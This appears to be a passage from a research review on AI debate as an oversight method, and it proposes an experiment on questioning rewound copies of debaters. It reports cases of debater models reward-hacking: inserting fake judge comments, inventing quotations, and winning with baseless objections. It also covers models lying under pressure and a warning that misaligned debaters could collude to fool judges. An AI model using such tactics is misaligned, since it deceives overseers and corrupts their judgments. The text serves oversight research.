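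These scores measure wording as well as content, so two answers that agree in substance can still get a low score. The difference between question types is more useful, and suggests that a debater should ask copies for narrow facts, such as a definition or a number, because honest copies are more likely to differ when they explain why something is true.

A stricter rule about what counts as a contradiction would also protect honest debaters. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) asks a model each multiple-choice question ten times and calls the model sure of its answer if at least nine replies are identical. An honest debater whose copies give a stray answer one time in twenty would fail this test about 9% of the time, compared with a 40% risk of being contradicted when an opponent may quote any of ten replies. Copies that answered yes or no at random would pass about 2% of the time.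 The researchers add that a sure answer isn't necessarily correct.

Repeated questions reveal lies that a single question misses. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models contradict their own beliefs when a prompt pressures them to lie. In a stricter version, the researchers run the same prompt ten times and count a model as lying if it lies even once. Every model did significantly worse under the ten-run rule. Like the OpenAI rule on repeated questions, this rule would treat an honest slip the same as an occasional lie.

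Some contradictions persist even when researchers take many more samples. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for pairs of differently phrased questions on which a model's answers showed a systematic bias. For example, a model might say that river A is longer than river B when asked one way, and that river B is longer than river A when asked another. For the eight models with the fewest such pairs, the researchers raised the number of responses per question from 20 to 100, and on average 76.52% of the pairs still met the criteria. In a debate, an opponent who knew about such a bias could use it to make an honest debater look like a liar.

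Contradictions can still be a useful sign of error. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one model cross-examined another over several turns about a factual claim and looked for inconsistencies. This substantially improved the detection of false claims. However, the examiner was not an opponent, and there was no debate before a judge. The result supports the idea that false claims are harder to keep consistent than true ones, at least when a model is mistaken rather than trying to deceive.

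### Questions that everyone hears

The best-known experiments with language-model debaters let judges ask questions, but not privately. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had pairs of models argue about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. One debater defended the right answer to a comprehension question and the other a wrong one. They argued for three rounds, both writing at the same time in each round, with at most 150 words per turn. A program checked whether their quotations came from the story.

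| Judge | No help | One adviser, right half the time | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The figures are the judges' accuracy. In another version, called interactive debate, the judge could comment or ask a question after each round. These comments and questions went into the transcript, which both debaters could read for the rest of the debate. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion by language models, notes that the judge's participation had little effect on the accuracy of human judges.

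That result isn't evidence against private questions. The debaters in these trials could see the whole debate so far when they answered, so they could make each reply fit it. The two debaters were often copies of the same model, but nobody rewound either one or consulted an earlier copy.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also includes a judge who asks questions. In one set-up, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge reads the transcript and then has to choose "an impactful question" for the adviser. The judge can press the adviser for details, but can't compare its answer with that of a copy that hasn't seen the earlier questions.

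Later work has mostly used shared transcripts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) uses 200 debates in which one model defends a true statement and another a false one. In each of three rounds, both models write at the same time after reading the earlier rounds, so the study tests how judges respond to open debate. The title gives the main result.

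### Training debaters to win

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. If the reward comes from a judge model, the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether an opponent prevents this. They trained one model to play both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who attacked her solutions. A weaker model decided who won without seeing the correct answers.

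On new problems, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% when she faced the judge alone, and 77.3% when a program checked her answers against the correct ones. More importantly, her accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with Bob, but fell without him. As it fell, her rewards kept rising, and she began to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob.

Nobody questioned the debaters separately. The judge read the whole exchange except the debaters' private reasoning. In the main version, Alice spoke only once, before Bob's critique. She had no later turn in which she could change her meaning, so questioning an earlier copy of her would have added little.

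A longer version gave Alice a rebuttal. This made no difference with the normal judge in preliminary runs, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Cross-examination could matter more in this version, because Alice writes the rebuttal knowing what Bob has attacked.

The DeepMind training program already rewinds debates. It picks a turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed, samples several independent replies from that point, and uses the rewards for these replies to improve the model. The same samples could show whether a debater gives conflicting accounts of its own argument, but the program doesn't use them this way.

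The study also shows how a critic can mislead a judge without shifting the meaning of its own claims. With no word limit, Bob wrote long critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited him to 150 words. With the weakened judge, he often invented quotations from Alice's solution. A program that compares each quotation with the original text, like the one Khan and colleagues used, would catch these inventions without any copies.

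In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only Alice's first answer matters once training is over. They accept that Bob may lie, provided that his attacks lead her to better solutions. They also warn that already misaligned debaters could easily collude to fool the judge. Earlier copies would not help then, because the OpenAI rules rely on the opponent to ask the damaging question.

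Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a July 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, who trained a smaller model on easier mathematics problems. The model's solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with baseless objections. In the longer debates, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct and then condemned it in the last turn. Both statements were in the transcript, but the weak judge still tended to reject correct solutions. Showing a judge that a debater has contradicted itself therefore helps only if the judge counts the contradiction against it.

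### Many samples from the same point

Arcadia Alignment looked for a less resource-intensive way to study what training would do. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then simulated stronger debaters by favouring the samples that a weaker judge scored highest for each debater's side, a method called best-of-N. The main experiments covered 28 questions about programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles.

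On the programming questions, choosing solutions only by the judge's score made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critique to each solution removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference, perhaps because the questions were too easy for a better critic to matter. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming questions and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

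Each group of samples consists of separate copies run from the same point. For a single solution, copies of the solution's author write a total of 1,000 rebuttals to 50 different critiques. Comparing these rebuttals could show directly whether the author describes its solution differently depending on the critique. Arcadia used the samples only to find winning arguments, and no debater could ask a copy a question or quote its answer. Because of cost, the debaters also had no private reasoning, so the copies shared no hidden notes.

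Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate without training the models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a model proposes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic may agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Compared with letting the proposer argue alone, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no significant effect for the other two.

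In preliminary runs with one model, they also let the judge ask questions between rounds. This had no significant effect on accuracy, so they dropped it. They then removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening argument. Their updated results in *When does debate help a weak judge?* include these scores:

| Task | Debaters / judge | Full debate | Debate without rebuttals | Proposer alone |
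|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 |

Rebuttals made little difference on these tasks, which suggests that debaters have little to gain by changing their story, since a finished program means the same thing in every round. Cross-examination would probably have little effect on such tasks either, and a null result would be weak evidence about its effect on arguments like the one about the iceberg.

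Elasky and colleagues also found that some judges summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it. Such a judge may treat a quotation from an earlier copy as more testimony, without comparing it with what the debater says now.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Prover-estimator debate relies on separate questioning at its last level, where Alice supplies evidence without seeing the rest of the debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play it on the kind of reading-comprehension questions that Khan and colleagues used. The prover, in Alice's role, split the claim that an answer was correct into smaller claims, and the estimator, in Bob's role, gave each a probability. Stronger models, in place of human judges, decided whether the final claim was true.

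The main runs trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, separately as the estimator and the prover. The estimator learned to minimize the squared difference between its probabilities and the stronger models' verdicts. The prover was trained by reinforcement learning, with one update for every five updates to the estimator.

Neither learned its task. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters were no more successful, and the larger model took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near one half even though it could read the story.

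Guan and Hou write that their results do not refute the theory. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from training, and argue that the problem is structural. Their evidence for this is weak, because their models were too small to break up a claim sensibly. They list model size, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the limitations. They also did not construct any obfuscated arguments to test.

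The experiment also left out the protocol's separate questioning. The estimator saw the same context as the prover throughout. At the last level, the stronger models judged the claim directly and took a majority vote of several independent checks. Nobody asked a copy of the prover for evidence without showing it the debate, so the failure does not show whether that step works.

### The missing comparison

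The closest experimental work on separate questioning concerns partners rather than opponents. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) turn several kinds of interactive proof into games that neural networks learn to play. In one, a weak verifier questions two provers through separate channels. They list the complexity class of this game as NEXP, compared with PSPACE for a game with one prover. For example, the verifier could check whether a program meets its specification by sending part of the program, or one prover's answer, to a second prover that has not seen the first conversation.

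Hammond and Adam-Day ran experiments on a toy graph problem and on using language models to check programs. Their verifiers learn from labelled examples, so a verifier may do well on average and still be vulnerable to deception on particular questions. The theorem behind NEXP rules this out, because it limits the chance that a false proof succeeds for each question. Their game with two separate provers also has no opponent who looks for lies, so it is a different test from giving debaters access to earlier copies of each other.

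None of the debate experiments with language models described above isolates the effect of consulting an earlier copy. To do so, researchers would need to run the same debates with and without such copies. They would keep the questions, debaters, judge and word limits the same and compare three conditions:

1. Nobody asks questions.
2. A debater may ask the opponent a question, and the opponent answers with the whole debate in its context.
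3. A debater may ask the same kind of question, but a copy of the opponent answers from the point at which it made the disputed statement.

In the second and third conditions, the judge would see one question and one answer of the same maximum length. The difference between the first two conditions would measure the value of asking questions at all, and the difference between the last two would measure the value of rewinding. Without the second condition, it would be unclear whether any improvement came simply from giving the judge more text.

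The tasks should let a liar change what its claims mean, as the physics puzzles did, but still have known answers. Researchers would also have to record separately how often a copy's answer exposes a liar and how often it discredits an honest debater, because average accuracy would barely change if the second happened almost as often as the first.

Such a test would need more debates than most existing studies include. Researchers would need about 1,100 independent debates in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 in each, they could reliably detect only a rise of about 11 points. Using the same questions in every condition should reduce the number of debates needed.

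The copies themselves would add little to the cost. Having ten copies answer each of three questions in 1,100 debates would take 33,000 short calls to a model. Arcadia Alignment budgeted 52,500 calls for a single question.

A test without training might still miss the main effect. In the DeepMind study, most of the benefit of an opponent appeared only after long training, when Alice would otherwise have learned to fool the judge. Cross-examination might work similarly if it meant that Alice gained nothing by learning to shift meanings between rounds. Researchers could test this in the version with a rebuttal and a weakened judge by letting Bob question a copy of Alice from just after her first answer. They would then compare Alice's accuracy late in training with that of another Alice who had answered the same questions with Bob's critique already in her context.
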